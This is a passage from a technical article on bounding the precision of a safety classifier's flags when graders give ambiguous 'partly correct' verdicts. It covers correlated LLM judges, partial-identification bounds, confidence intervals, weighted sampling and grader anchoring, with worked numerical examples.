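| Counted as wrong | 95% | 66% | 75% |
| Dropped | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| Counted as right | 88% | 90% | 90% |

The two extremes return the strict and lenient counts exactly. The middle row uses the error rates from the worked example. Its 82 percent estimate resolves the problem of partly correct verdicts only if the judge, which was measured only on the flags that people found easy, does equally well on the rest.

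### Correcting a judge with a human-labelled sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about how accurate the judge is. The judge labels every flag, people label a random sample of them, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall figure:

$$\hat\theta = \text{judge's rate on all flags} + (\text{human rate} - \text{judge's rate})\text{ on the sample}$$

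Suppose the judge confirms 78 percent of 20,000 flags, and 80 percent of the 200 that people also graded. The method adjusts for this difference. If the partly correct verdicts count as wrong, the human rate on the 200 is 75 percent, 5 points below the judge's, so the estimate is 78 − 5 = 73 percent. If they count as right, the human rate is 90 percent, 10 points above the judge's, and the estimate is 78 + 10 = 88 percent.

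Those two estimates are 15 points apart, the same as the original bounds. The judge's answers are the same in both calculations, so they cancel out of the difference, and the gap always equals the share of human verdicts that were "partly correct". A good judge can greatly reduce the sampling error with this method, but it can't replace the yes or no that the human grader didn't give.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

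Dawid and Skene's method would avoid the need for human verdicts if LLM judges erred independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, mostly on whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was 72 percent accurate, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent.

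Kohli converts this dependence into a number of effective votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is 2.2. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 percent on the same dataset, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, and in its best result across four datasets it closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting.

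Some of those errors may have been defensible readings of texts that also divided the human labellers. But even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models amounted to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels amounted to roughly four to six independent votes, so treating errors as independent is a better approximation for people than for language models, though still a poor one.

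More accurate judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies. On a general benchmark of paired replies, the judges were correct about 92 percent of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their accuracy was 71 percent and the correlation between their errors was 0.60, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of six such judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 2.0 to 3.1, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

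Neither study asked judges to check a classifier's flags. In that task, a vague rubric gives judges one more reason to make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, 10,000 flags had an apparent precision of 80 percent, and all three judges confirmed 5,834 of them. Suppose that 1,000 of those 5,834 flags are on replies that quote a slur to explain its history. All three judges treat such quotation as offensive, but the rubric's owner meant to allow it. True precision is then about 70 percent. The votes are the same as before, so no analysis of them can detect the error.

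The economists Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more drastic version of this point. They study the share of texts that belong in a category, such as toxic comments. The same mathematics covers precision if the texts are flags and the category is "right". Let *p*(*u*) be how often the judges give a particular pattern of answers *u*, and let *q*₁(*u*) and *q*₀(*u*) be how often they give it for right and wrong flags. Then

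$$p(u) = \theta\,q_1(u) + (1-\theta)\,q_0(u)$$

Suppose the judges answer the same way whether a flag is right or wrong, so that *q*₁ = *q*₀ = *p*. The equation then holds for every *θ* from 0 to 1. So if judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, we can't learn anything about precision from their agreement, however many judges and flags there are.

Chen and colleagues show that it doesn't help to assume only that right flags get at least as many confirmations as wrong ones, because the two could still get the same number, and then the judges' votes would be useless. Nobody thinks good judges are that useless, but a team has to say how much better than useless its judges are, and it needs evidence from outside the votes to do so.

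### Error rates known only as limits

Suppose the team trusts only that the judge's sensitivity is at least *a* and its specificity at least *b*. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{w+b-1}{b}\right\} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\ \frac{w}{a}\right\}$$

The upper bound comes from assuming that the judge never confirms a wrong flag. All the confirmed flags are then right, and they make up at least a share *a* of the right flags, so there are at most *w*/*a* right flags. The lower bound comes from assuming that the judge confirms every right flag and as many wrong ones as its specificity allows. These bounds are sharp for a yes-or-no judge and hold without assuming independence.

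With the earlier numbers, *w* = 0.80, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.90, the lower bound is 0.70/0.90, or 78 percent, and the upper bound is 0.80/0.95, or 84 percent. Assuming that both error rates are exactly at their limits gives the single figure of 82 percent. Treating the rates only as limits gives a range six points wide, which is fairly narrow because the judge is so accurate.

The limits must hold among flagged outputs, but a team may have measured its judge on all outputs. Most harmless outputs are easy to judge, such as cake recipes, and the classifier doesn't flag them. The harmless outputs it does flag are mostly confusing ones, so a judge with a specificity of 90 percent on all outputs might have only 60 percent on flagged ones. The range would then be 67 to 84 percent, and the correction for known rates would give 73 percent instead of 82. The 30 flags that human graders called partly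 correct are probably among the hardest for the judge too.

#### Toxic comments

Chen and colleagues applied their bounds to 1,000 texts that three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, had labelled toxic or not. Experts had determined the true labels, and 65 percent of the texts were toxic. The models' errors were far from independent. All three missed the same 14 percent of the toxic texts, whereas independent errors at the same rates would have produced an overlap of under 5 percent. All three also wrongly flagged the same 4.3 percent of the harmless texts, about 16 times the share that independent errors would have produced.

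| Information used | Bounds on the share of toxic texts |
|---|---|
| Number of models voting "toxic", with average error rates | 35 to 73 percent |
| Each model's own answers and error rates | 50 to 71 percent |
| The same, with cautious limits on the error rates | 47 to 74 percent |

All three ranges contain the true 65 percent. Keeping track of which model gave which answer nearly halved the width of the range, because GPT-4 caught 80 percent of toxic texts and Claude 2 only 35 percent, and a vote count gives their answers equal weight. GPT-4's answers alone give the same range, 50 to 71 percent, so the other two models added nothing. For a further 28,194 texts, the researchers had only the vote counts, and the bounds were 55 and 100 percent.

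Applying the correction for known error rates to GPT-4 gives exactly 65 percent, the true share. This match is not evidence that the correction works, because the error rates were measured on the same 1,000 texts, so the formula must reproduce the true share. The cautious limits in the last row allow for sampling error in the measured rates, but a full treatment would also measure those rates on separate texts.

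Asking one model the same question several times can also narrow the bounds, if the team keeps the whole distribution of answers. In a simulation with five questions per item, a true share of 65 percent and limits of 70 percent on both error rates, the average number of yes answers gave a range of 38 to 81 percent, and the full distribution narrowed it to 48 to 78 percent. The full distribution ruled out 81 percent because a share that high would require 19 percent of the items to have received no yes answers, and only 12 percent had received none.

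### Choosing the best estimate within the limits

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses limits on a judge's error rates to improve a single estimate of the failure rate. It combines a small set of outputs that both people and the judge labelled with a much larger set that only the judge labelled. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the failure rate and the judge's error rates that make all those labels most probable. With few human labels, the best-fitting error rates can be implausible, so the method confines each error rate to an interval.

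The intervals come from the human-labelled set. For instance, if the judge confirms 95 of 100 flags that people called right, its sensitivity must lie between about 91 and 97 percent. These are 75 percent credible intervals, narrow enough to miss the true rate fairly often. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample.

The exchange seems worthwhile when human labels are scarce. On a safety dataset, they used a larger model as judge to estimate how often the language model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, was about 9 percent lower than with the best existing methods. It was more than 30 percent lower when they also grouped replies by the judge's confidence and had few human labels. Results on toxic comments were similar, but the reductions were smaller, at up to 9 and 23 percent.

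If the limits are wrong, collecting more data will not remove the bias. When most flags are right, sensitivity matters more than specificity. In the earlier example, if sensitivity were 0.90 instead of the assumed 0.95, true precision would be 87.5 percent, five points above the estimate. The same error in specificity would put true precision only one point away from the estimate.

The method suits a team that wants its estimate to be close on average, but a team that wants to know which values it can't rule out is better off with the bounds. The method assumes the human labels are correct and handles only yes-or-no verdicts, though Shen and colleagues mention verdicts with more than two levels as a possible extension.

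### Bounds from weak labels

A team may have no reliable verdicts, only weak labels, such as whether a text contains a word from a list of offensive words. Maia Polo and colleagues showed that these labels can still bound precision. For each combination of weak labels, a "label model" estimates what share of texts belong in the category, and the team knows what share its classifier flags. The team doesn't know how much these two groups of texts overlap, so the bounds cover every possible overlap.

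In an example with 1,000 posts, 200 contain a word from the list. The label model estimates that 160 of those are hateful, and the classifier flags 150 of the 200. That leaves only 40 harmless posts, so between 110 and 150 of these flags are right. Among the other 800 posts, an estimated 40 are hateful and the classifier flags 50, so between 0 and 40 of these flags are right. In total, 110 to 190 of the 200 flags are right, so precision is between 55 and 95 percent.

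A better word list would narrow the range. If 190 of the 200 posts with a listed word were hateful and only 8 of the others were, precision would lie between 70 and 79 percent. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that, in general, the bounds narrow as the weak labels come closer to determining the true label. When they classified YouTube comments as spam, labels from three prompts to a language model gave uninformative bounds. Adding five good labels narrowed the bounds sharply, but adding random labels did not.

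The label model is the method's main weakness, because fitting it without true labels requires assumptions about how the weak labels err. In their test on a hate-speech detector, the weak labels came from a word list, a sentiment analyser and two language models. An off-the-shelf label model gave bounds much like those from a model fitted to the true labels. They also prove that a small error in the label model shifts the bounds by a proportionately small amount. But the error may not be small if all the weak labels misjudge quoted slurs in the same way.

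### Modest assumptions about the 30 flags

A team can also skip the model of grader error and make a limited assumption about the partly correct flags. For example, assuming that at least half of the 30 are right narrows the range to between 82.5 and 90 percent, but the team needs a reason for choosing half.

An LLM judge could supply a reason. Suppose it confirms 20 of the 30 flags, and the team trusts that its sensitivity is at least 80 percent and its specificity at least 70 percent on such flags. The formula from Chen and colleagues then gives a range of 52 to 83 percent for the share that are right, and about 83 to 87.5 percent for overall precision. To justify the minimums for sensitivity and specificity, the team would need partly correct flags that were later shown to be right or wrong, such as cases where someone found the missing photo. Thirty flags would also leave a lot of sampling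 error, so this works best in a large audit.

*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2021) lists other assumptions that a team can combine. The team might assume that the share of wrong answers is below some cap, that small errors are more likely than large ones, or that errors run in only one direction. Each of these is a linear constraint on the unknown frequencies, so standard software can find the highest and lowest values that satisfy them all. The team can then drop an assumption or loosen a cap and see how much the range changes.

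Their example of a one-directional error is a survey about drug use, where users may deny it but few people would falsely admit to it. Graders' errors might also run in one direction. If graders call a flag partly correct only when they think it is wrong and want to soften the rejection, all of those 30 flags are wrong and the strict count is exact. If they use the answer only for small complaints about good flags, the lenient count is exact. A few conversations with the graders might therefore narrow the interval more than a second judge would.

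### Recording why a verdict was partly correct

Some answers are missing for reasons that have nothing to do with the answer. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, used this to narrow the bounds on how many people in rural Malawi had HIV. The survey had no test result for 29 percent of living participants in 2004 and 42 percent in 2008. People who refused a test or were in hospital might well have had a different infection rate from the rest. People who had moved away, or whose results the survey had lost, more plausibly had the same rate as everyone else of the same sex and region.

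For flags, let *p*₀ be the number of partly correct verdicts whose reason is unrelated to whether the flag is right, and *p*₁ the number of all the others. If the *p*₀ flags are right as often as flags in general, their results from the survey give

$$\frac{c}{n-p_0} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{c+p_1}{n-p_0}$$

So the team can drop the flags with an unrelated reason and keep the worst and best cases for the others. In the earlier example, 12 of the 30 partly correct flags concern a dose in a missing photo and 18 concern a quoted slur.

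| Reasons treated as unrelated to the truth | Range for precision |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0 to 90.0 percent |
| Missing photo | 79.8 to 89.4 percent |
| Missing photo and quoted slur | 88.2 percent |

The last row is the familiar figure from dropping every partly correct verdict. Jiang and Ding recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis, moving one reason at a time to the "unrelated" group, because it is often debatable where a reason belongs. In their survey, for example, a person's temporary absence might have been related to HIV.

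The new bounds for Malawi were much narrower. For women in the northern region in 2006, the earlier bounds on the infection rate were 4.7 to 23.7 percent, and the new ones were 5.8 to 6.7 percent. Even the smallest improvement, for men in the south in 2004, cut the width by 41 percent. The survey data also allowed a partial check of the assumptions. HIV infection is permanent, so a later negative test shows that the person was negative earlier, and enough such results could have contradicted the claim that a reason was unrelated to infection. None of the groups failed this check. In an audit, a photo that turns up later could provide the same kind of check.

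Whether the missing photos tell the team anything about the flags' correctness depends on how they went missing. If a storage fault deleted images at random, the 12 flags should resemble other flags on replies about photos, so the team should compare them with those flags rather than with flags for harassment. If 28 such flags still have their photos and 21 of those flags are right, the team would expect 9 of the 12 to be right, and precision would lie between 79.5 and 88.5 percent. If users deleted the photos after getting bad advice, the reason for the deletion is related to whether the flags are right, and the 12 flags belong with the others.

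"Partly correct" as a whole is probably related to the truth. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests for small language models, found that ambiguous labels were concentrated on harder prompts and especially on low-quality or confusing replies. The label partly reflected how poorly a model wrote, and didn't identify a distinct group of partly safe replies.

Jiang and Ding advise survey designers to record the reason for each missing answer, and a grading form could do so with one extra field. A grader who picks "partly correct" would also tick "evidence missing", "rule unclear", "only part of the label holds", "wrong severity" or "readers would differ". The team could then send someone to look for the photos and ask the rubric's owner about the slurs. Before hearing back from either, it would already know that one ruling will settle all 18 quotations. Precision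 is therefore either 79.8 or 89.4 percent, assuming the photos are missing at random and ignoring any firm verdicts the ruling would overturn.

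## Sampling error and wrong firm verdicts

The bounds of 75 and 90 percent leave out sampling error and depend on every firm verdict being right, so a team that reports only the bounds overstates what it knows.

### Confidence intervals for the bounds

Each bound is an ordinary proportion. Its standard error, the typical distance between a sample's figure and the true one, follows from the usual formula. For the strict and lenient counts it is

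$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.031 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.021$$

A conventional 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. If the team lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound by that much, it gets an interval of 69.0 to 94.2 percent. About 95 percent of samples would give an interval that contains the whole range between the true bounds.

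Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that a researcher may only want to cover the true value, which takes a shorter interval. Suppose true precision is 75 percent, right at the lower bound. The interval misses it if the sample's strict count is much too high. An error in the lenient count hardly matters, because that count would have to be more than 15 points too low, about seven standard errors, to cause a miss. The true value can't be close to both bounds, so the team can allow the full 5 percent risk of error at each end instead of splitting it. That reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645, and the interval becomes 70.0 to 93.5 percent.

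Imbens and Manski say that the choice between the two intervals depends on the application. If the partly correct flags all concern missing photos, there is one true precision, and the shorter interval covers it. If they are jokes that the rubric's owner could rule on either way, the team may want the longer interval, which covers the precision under every possible ruling. In this example the two intervals differ by less than two points in total, so the choice between them affects the result much less than the 30 partly correct flags do.

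The shorter interval needs an adjustment when there are very few partly correct verdicts. With 150 correct flags, 50 incorrect and none partly correct, the ordinary interval is 69.0 to 81.0 percent. If one of the incorrect flags becomes partly correct, a multiplier of 1.645 gives 70.0 to 80.5 percent. The team has become less sure about a flag, yet its interval has shrunk. Imbens and Manski avoid this by choosing a multiplier *C* that depends on the width of the range:

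$$\Phi\!\left(C + \frac{\text{width of the range}}{\text{larger standard error}}\right) - \Phi(-C) = 0.95$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. When the width is zero, *C* is 1.96. With two partly correct flags, *C* is about 1.82, and with 30 it is 1.645 to three decimal places.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found an unstated assumption in Imbens and Manski's proof. The method works only if the width of the range can be estimated very accurately from the data when that width is close to zero. Strict and lenient counts from one sample meet this condition. For instance, if graders never answer "partly correct", every sample gives a width of exactly zero.

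When the two bounds come from separate samples, the lower bound can come out above the upper one by chance. Suppose one group of graders checks 100 flags and confirms only the clear cases, while another checks a different 100 and rejects only the clear mistakes. If they confirm 80 and 78 flags, the lower bound is 80 percent and the upper bound is 78 percent. For separate samples, Stoye's (2020) *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* combines two intervals. One extends the bounds outward by 1.64 standard errors, and the other is an ordinary 95 percent interval around a weighted average of the bounds. Here, the combined interval runs from about 73 to 85 percent.

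More grading shrinks the sampling error but leaves the 15 points.

| Flags graded, in the same proportions | 95 percent interval for true precision | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.0 to 93.5 percent | 23.5 points |
| 2,000 | 73.4 to 91.1 percent | 17.7 points |
| 20,000 | 74.5 to 90.3 percent | 15.8 points |
| Unlimited | 75.0 to 90.0 percent | 15.0 points |

Grading another 1,800 flags would narrow the original interval by about six points, roughly as much as finding the photos for 12 of the partly correct flags.

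These calculations assume that each flag is an independent draw. A team learns less from 20 flags in one long conversation than from 20 flags in separate conversations, because the same misunderstanding may run through the whole conversation. Reynolds (2026) had this problem in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, which tested an LLM judge on 54 outputs from three models answering the same 18 prompts. Reynolds therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with Reynolds on whether an output had done its task was 0.26, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.54.

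Suppose the 200 flags come from 50 conversations with four flags each, and the correlation between verdicts within a conversation is 0.5. Each conversation is then equivalent to 1.6 independent flags by the formula used earlier for correlated judges, so the 200 flags are equivalent to 80 independent ones. The interval for true precision widens to between 67 and 96 percent.

### Flags sampled at different rates

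Audit teams often grade more items where they expect mistakes. In a typical case, *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked software that flags people who appear in both the training and test data of a face recognition system. The researchers sorted the flags into six bands by similarity score and graded ten from each, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where they expected precision to be lowest. This oversampled doubtful flags, so they weighted each band's precision by the total number of flags in that band.

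The same correction applies to both bounds. Suppose a classifier raises 900 high-confidence flags and 100 low-confidence flags, and the team grades 50 of each.

| Group | Flags raised | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Range for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 900 | 45 | 3 | 2 | 90 to 96 percent |
| Low confidence | 100 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 to 80 percent |

The high-confidence group makes up nine tenths of the flags, so the bounds for all 1,000 are

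$$0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.85 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.944$$

Adding up the 100 verdicts without the weights would give a range of 65 to 88 percent, which is too low and more than twice as wide as it should be. Most of the partly correct verdicts come from the low-confidence group, which makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the flags.

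When flags have many different chances of selection, the team can weight each one by the inverse of its chance, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* does. A flag with a 1 in 18 chance stands for 18 flags. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses automatic scores to help decide which items people grade, but its basic estimate averages only the human grades.

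Sampling low-confidence flags heavily increases the standard error of the lower bound. In the example, the standard error is 3.9 points, and 97 percent of the sampling variance comes from the high-confidence group, where each graded flag represents 18 flags. If the team had graded 85 high-confidence flags and 15 low-confidence ones, the standard error would have been 3.2 points. The even split makes sense only if the team also wants to assess low-confidence flags separately, perhaps because it is considering raising the threshold.

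Oversampling also can't guarantee enough rare cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) set out to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark to measure a scanner's recall. The researchers still had trouble finding the 100 real violations they wanted, and their confidence intervals were wide.

Low-confidence groups can contain many truly ambiguous items. The classifier in *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, set aside items with middling confidence, and the study's main count excluded them. A manual check of 50 found 22 real vulnerabilities, 19 harmless items and nine edge cases on which experts also disagreed. The share with real vulnerabilities was therefore between 44 and 62 percent, depending on how the edge cases are counted and before accounting for sampling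 error.

Grouping flags by confidence also makes it less risky to drop the unclear ones. *Contamination at the Operating Point* leaves out images with no usable face within each confidence band. In the example, dropping the partly correct verdicts within each group gives 45/47 and 20/30, or 92.8 percent after weighting. This assumes that partly correct flags are right as often as other flags of similar confidence, which is more plausible than assuming they are right as often as all other flags.

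### When firm verdicts can be wrong

Statisticians have long worried about a few bad records distorting an average, and they usually use estimators that bad records can't move very far. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, instead asked what range of answers remains possible if some records are wrong. They assume only a cap on the share of wrong records, and they argue that users of the other methods rely on such a cap without stating it. In the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995), they conclude that estimating bounds is more natural than estimating a single figure the data can't determine.

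For a yes-or-no quantity, their result is simple. If at most a share *λ* of the records are wrong, the true share of yes lies within *λ* of the recorded share. There are *n* − *p* firm verdicts, so the bounds on precision become

$$\frac{c - \lambda(n-p)}{n} \;\le\; \text{precision} \;\le\; \frac{c + p + \lambda(n-p)}{n}$$

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off there. At the lower end, every wrong verdict is a bad flag that a grader accepted. At the upper end, every wrong verdict is a good flag that a grader rejected.

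| Cap on wrong firm verdicts | Most that could be wrong, out of 170 | Range for precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 75.0 to 90.0 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 | 74.5 to 90.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 8 | 71.0 to 94.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 17 | 66.5 to 98.5 percent |
| 12 percent | 20 | 65.0 to 100 percent |

In the last row, all 20 "incorrect" verdicts could be mistakes, so the team could no longer rule out a perfect classifier. Horowitz and Manski use the term "identification breakdown point" for the cap at which a bound reaches its natural limit. They also quote a textbook on robust statistics that describes gross errors in 1 to 10 percent of routine data as normal. In this audit, an error rate of 1 percent would change little, while a rate of 10 percent would give a range of 32 points.

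With sampling error and a 5 percent cap on wrong firm verdicts, the 95 percent interval for true precision is about 66 to 98 percent. The partly correct verdicts account for 15 of those 32 percentage points. Sampling error and possible mistakes in the firm verdicts add about eight points each.

This is pessimistic, because each endpoint assumes that all the mistakes go in the same direction. A team that knows the direction needs to adjust only one endpoint. If its graders read the rubric too strictly, as the person in Lim and Neo's check did, they will have rejected good flags, so only the upper bound needs to rise.

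Horowitz and Manski derive a narrower range for errors that occur regardless of the truth. Suppose a software fault overwrote up to 5 percent of the firm verdicts at random. The intact verdicts would still be a fair sample, and the range would be 74.5 to 93.9 percent. The lower bound hardly changes, because deleting a random set of verdicts leaves about the same proportion correct. Human mistakes probably aren't like this, since people are more likely to misjudge difficult flags.

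The cap needs evidence, which a team could get by choosing firm verdicts at random and having someone regrade them with more time and a better knowledge of the rubric. If 59 verdicts all hold up, the team can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of its firm verdicts are wrong. If one fails, the team needs a sample of 93 to reach the same conclusion. Regrading won't catch mistakes that both graders make. A team that knows its graders' actual error rates can correct for them instead, even group by group, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows. However, the correction increases the sampling error.

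### How far to trust a firm verdict

Some wrong verdicts are slips that a better grader would avoid, and others come from an unclear task. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to separate the two on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. Two graduate students who had played no part in making the reference labels applied the same codebooks as the language models. If the students departed from the reference labels at a rate *h* and a model at a rate *m*, the researchers attributed this much of the model's error to the task:

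$$m \times \frac{h}{h+m}$$

They did this separately for answers one step away from the reference label and for answers further away. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, the error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point on each of the four tasks, while the rest of the error fell. Better prompts had the same effect, which suggests that a stronger LLM judge would make fewer slips without agreeing much better on the unclear cases.

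However, the formula is crude because it compares how often people and models err, not whether they err on the same items. If a model errs exactly as often as people do, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the task, whatever caused them. The main results also rest on only 20 items per task. The general finding is plausible, but a team shouldn't use this formula to set the cap on wrong verdicts.

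The distinction between small and large errors is useful for an audit. If a grader answers "correct" when the right answer was "partly correct", the lower bound is half a point too high and the upper bound is unaffected. If the right answer was "incorrect", both bounds are half a point too high.

#### Seeing the machine's answer first

A grader who checks a flag normally sees the classifier's label next to the reply. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how much a visible label can influence people. They recruited 410 online workers to tag quotes from community conversations with themes from a codebook, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some workers also saw GPT-4's suggested tags.

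Without the suggestions, a majority of five workers chose 40 percent of GPT-4's tags. With them, the figure was 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the screen presented the tags. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the same tags were scored against the assisted workers' choices. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. The number of quotes tagged with one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

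Those workers weren't specialists, and the themes were open to interpretation, so trained graders with a clear rubric might be harder to sway. But a difference of that size could easily exceed a 5 percent cap on wrong verdicts. Graders would also err mostly by accepting the classifier's flags, so true precision could be well below the strict count.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* guarded against this with blind grading. One reviewer labelled 1,200 incident reports from the text alone, then looked at the votes of three language models and made a final decision. The blind label differed from the models' consensus on 75 percent of the reports, or about 900, while the final label differed on 553. The reviewer must therefore have switched to the models' answer on at least 347 reports after seeing it.

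The models may have noticed things the reviewer had missed, or the reviewer may have deferred to them. We can't tell which, because the study had only one reviewer, who was also one of its authors. The disagreement rate was high partly because the task had 20 overlapping categories, and a right-or-wrong check of a single flag should produce less disagreement. The study published both labels for every report, so others can at least re-examine the cases where the reviewer switched.

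Other projects differ in when, if ever, they reveal the model's answer. The reviewer in *Governance by Evidence* (2025) never saw the model's labels or reasons. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) revealed the model's labels after annotators had made their first judgment, and the model turned out to have caught some examples people had missed. Revealing the labels late keeps that benefit, provided the team saves the first judgment.

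When auditing flags, the team also has to mix in some replies that the classifier didn't flag. If every reply in the batch was flagged, graders know the classifier's answer even when the label is hidden.

Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, did something similar with software that names objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. When checked against a standard dataset, 12,139 of the boxes counted as failures, and Yen wanted to know how many of them contained real objects that the dataset didn't list. Two annotators judged 100 of these boxes without seeing the software's labels. Yen mixed in another 100 boxes as controls, half known to be good and half deliberately bad.

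Hiding the labels did not lower the share of boxes that people accepted. On the same 100 boxes, excluding areas such as sky and wall, Yen accepted 62.5 percent after weighting with the labels visible, and the two annotators accepted 74.6 and 64.0 percent without them. This is limited evidence against anchoring because different people did the two audits and answered slightly different questions. Without a label, an annotator can judge only whether the box holds an object, not whether it holds the object the software named.

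Both annotators accepted 96 percent of the good control boxes, and they rejected 94 and 98 percent of the bad ones. After Yen corrected for those error rates, their estimates for the disputed boxes still differed by 11 points, at 77 and 66 percent. Graders can therefore do almost equally well on clear cases and differ much more on disputed ones, so a cap based on clear cases may be much too low.

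Yen had also replaced one of the original annotators, whose estimate was 83 percent. That annotator had clearly broken the written instructions by counting areas of sky, wall and field as objects, but Yen reports making the replacement after seeing the result. A team that checks only the graders whose results look odd will tend to keep the ones whose results it expected.

#### Judges that don't use the middle answer

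An LLM judge can make the interval look narrow by turning partly correct cases into firm ones. Reynolds had labelled 11 of the 54 test outputs as partial successes. The judge labelled none of them partial and upgraded ten to full successes. It answered "partial" seven times, always for other outputs.

Reynolds then tried three judges, each with and without a description of the expected answer. None of the six combinations identified more than two of the 11 partial successes. The judge that agreed most often with Reynolds overall, at 78 percent, never answered "partial" when it had the description, so its score came entirely from the larger categories.

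The test was small, the judges were modest open-weight models, and one person wrote the prompts and all the reference labels. Even so, it suggests a check any team can make before using a judge for three-way verdicts. If a judge treated the 30 partly correct flags as Reynolds's first judge treated partial successes, it would upgrade about 27 of them to correct. Assuming it rejected the other three and matched the graders on the rest, the team would report a precision of 88.5 percent with no range.

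### Turning several graders into one verdict

With two yes-or-no graders, a team can produce a three-way verdict by treating a split as "partly correct". Yen's annotators both accepted 63.5 percent of the apparent failures (the strict rate), and at least one accepted 75.1 percent (the lenient rate). The difference of 11.6 points is the share on which they split. For an earlier pair, who could see the software's labels, the rates were 70.0 and 77.5 percent. Yen had written down the protocol for the label-free audit in advance, but it didn't specify how to combine two annotators' verdicts, and Yen reports the results both ways.

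More rules are possible if the graders themselves give three-way verdicts. Suppose two graders check the same 200 flags. Both answer "correct" for 138, "partly correct" for 12 and "incorrect" for 14. They disagree on the other 36, splitting between "correct" and "partly correct" on 20, between "partly correct" and "incorrect" on eight, and between "correct" and "incorrect" on eight.

| Rule | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Range for precision |
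|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm only if both graders give the same firm verdict | 138 | 48 | 14 | 69 to 93 percent |
| Use the harsher verdict | 138 | 32 | 30 | 69 to 85 percent |
| Use the kinder verdict | 166 | 20 | 14 | 83 to 93 percent |
| A firm verdict overrides "partly correct", and opposite verdicts count as "partly correct" | 158 | 20 | 22 | 79 to 89 percent |

The same verdicts can produce a range 10 or 24 points wide, depending on the rule. The first rule is the safest with two graders, since it gives a firm verdict only where neither objected. The last rule is reasonable if the grader who hesitated had missed something, but it also discards justified doubts.

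Requiring unanimity works less well as the number of graders grows. Suppose each grader independently misjudges 5 percent of clear flags. Two graders will agree on about 90 percent of those flags, but five will all agree on only 77 percent, so nearly a quarter of the clear flags would end up as "partly correct". Allowing one dissent out of five raises that 77 percent to 98 percent. Schroeder and colleagues saw a similar drop in practice, with unassisted workers choosing 40 percent of GPT-4's tags when three of the five had to agree, 24 percent when four did, and 8 percent when all five did.

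Direct contradictions between graders also set a minimum for the cap on wrong verdicts. The two graders gave 348 firm verdicts in total, and on eight flags one said "correct" and the other "incorrect". If each of those flags has a definite answer, at least eight of the firm verdicts (2.3 percent) are wrong, so a cap of 1 percent would be too low. The true rate could be higher, since both graders can make the same mistake. A team should choose its combining rule before grading starts and publish all six counts.

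## When the interval is narrow enough for a safety decision

Whether bounds are too wide to use, which is the main complaint about them, depends on the precision a team needs. A range of 75 to 90 percent is narrow enough for a team that needs at least 70 percent of its flags to be right, but a team that needs 80 percent can't tell from it whether its classifier is good enough.

### Meeting a required level

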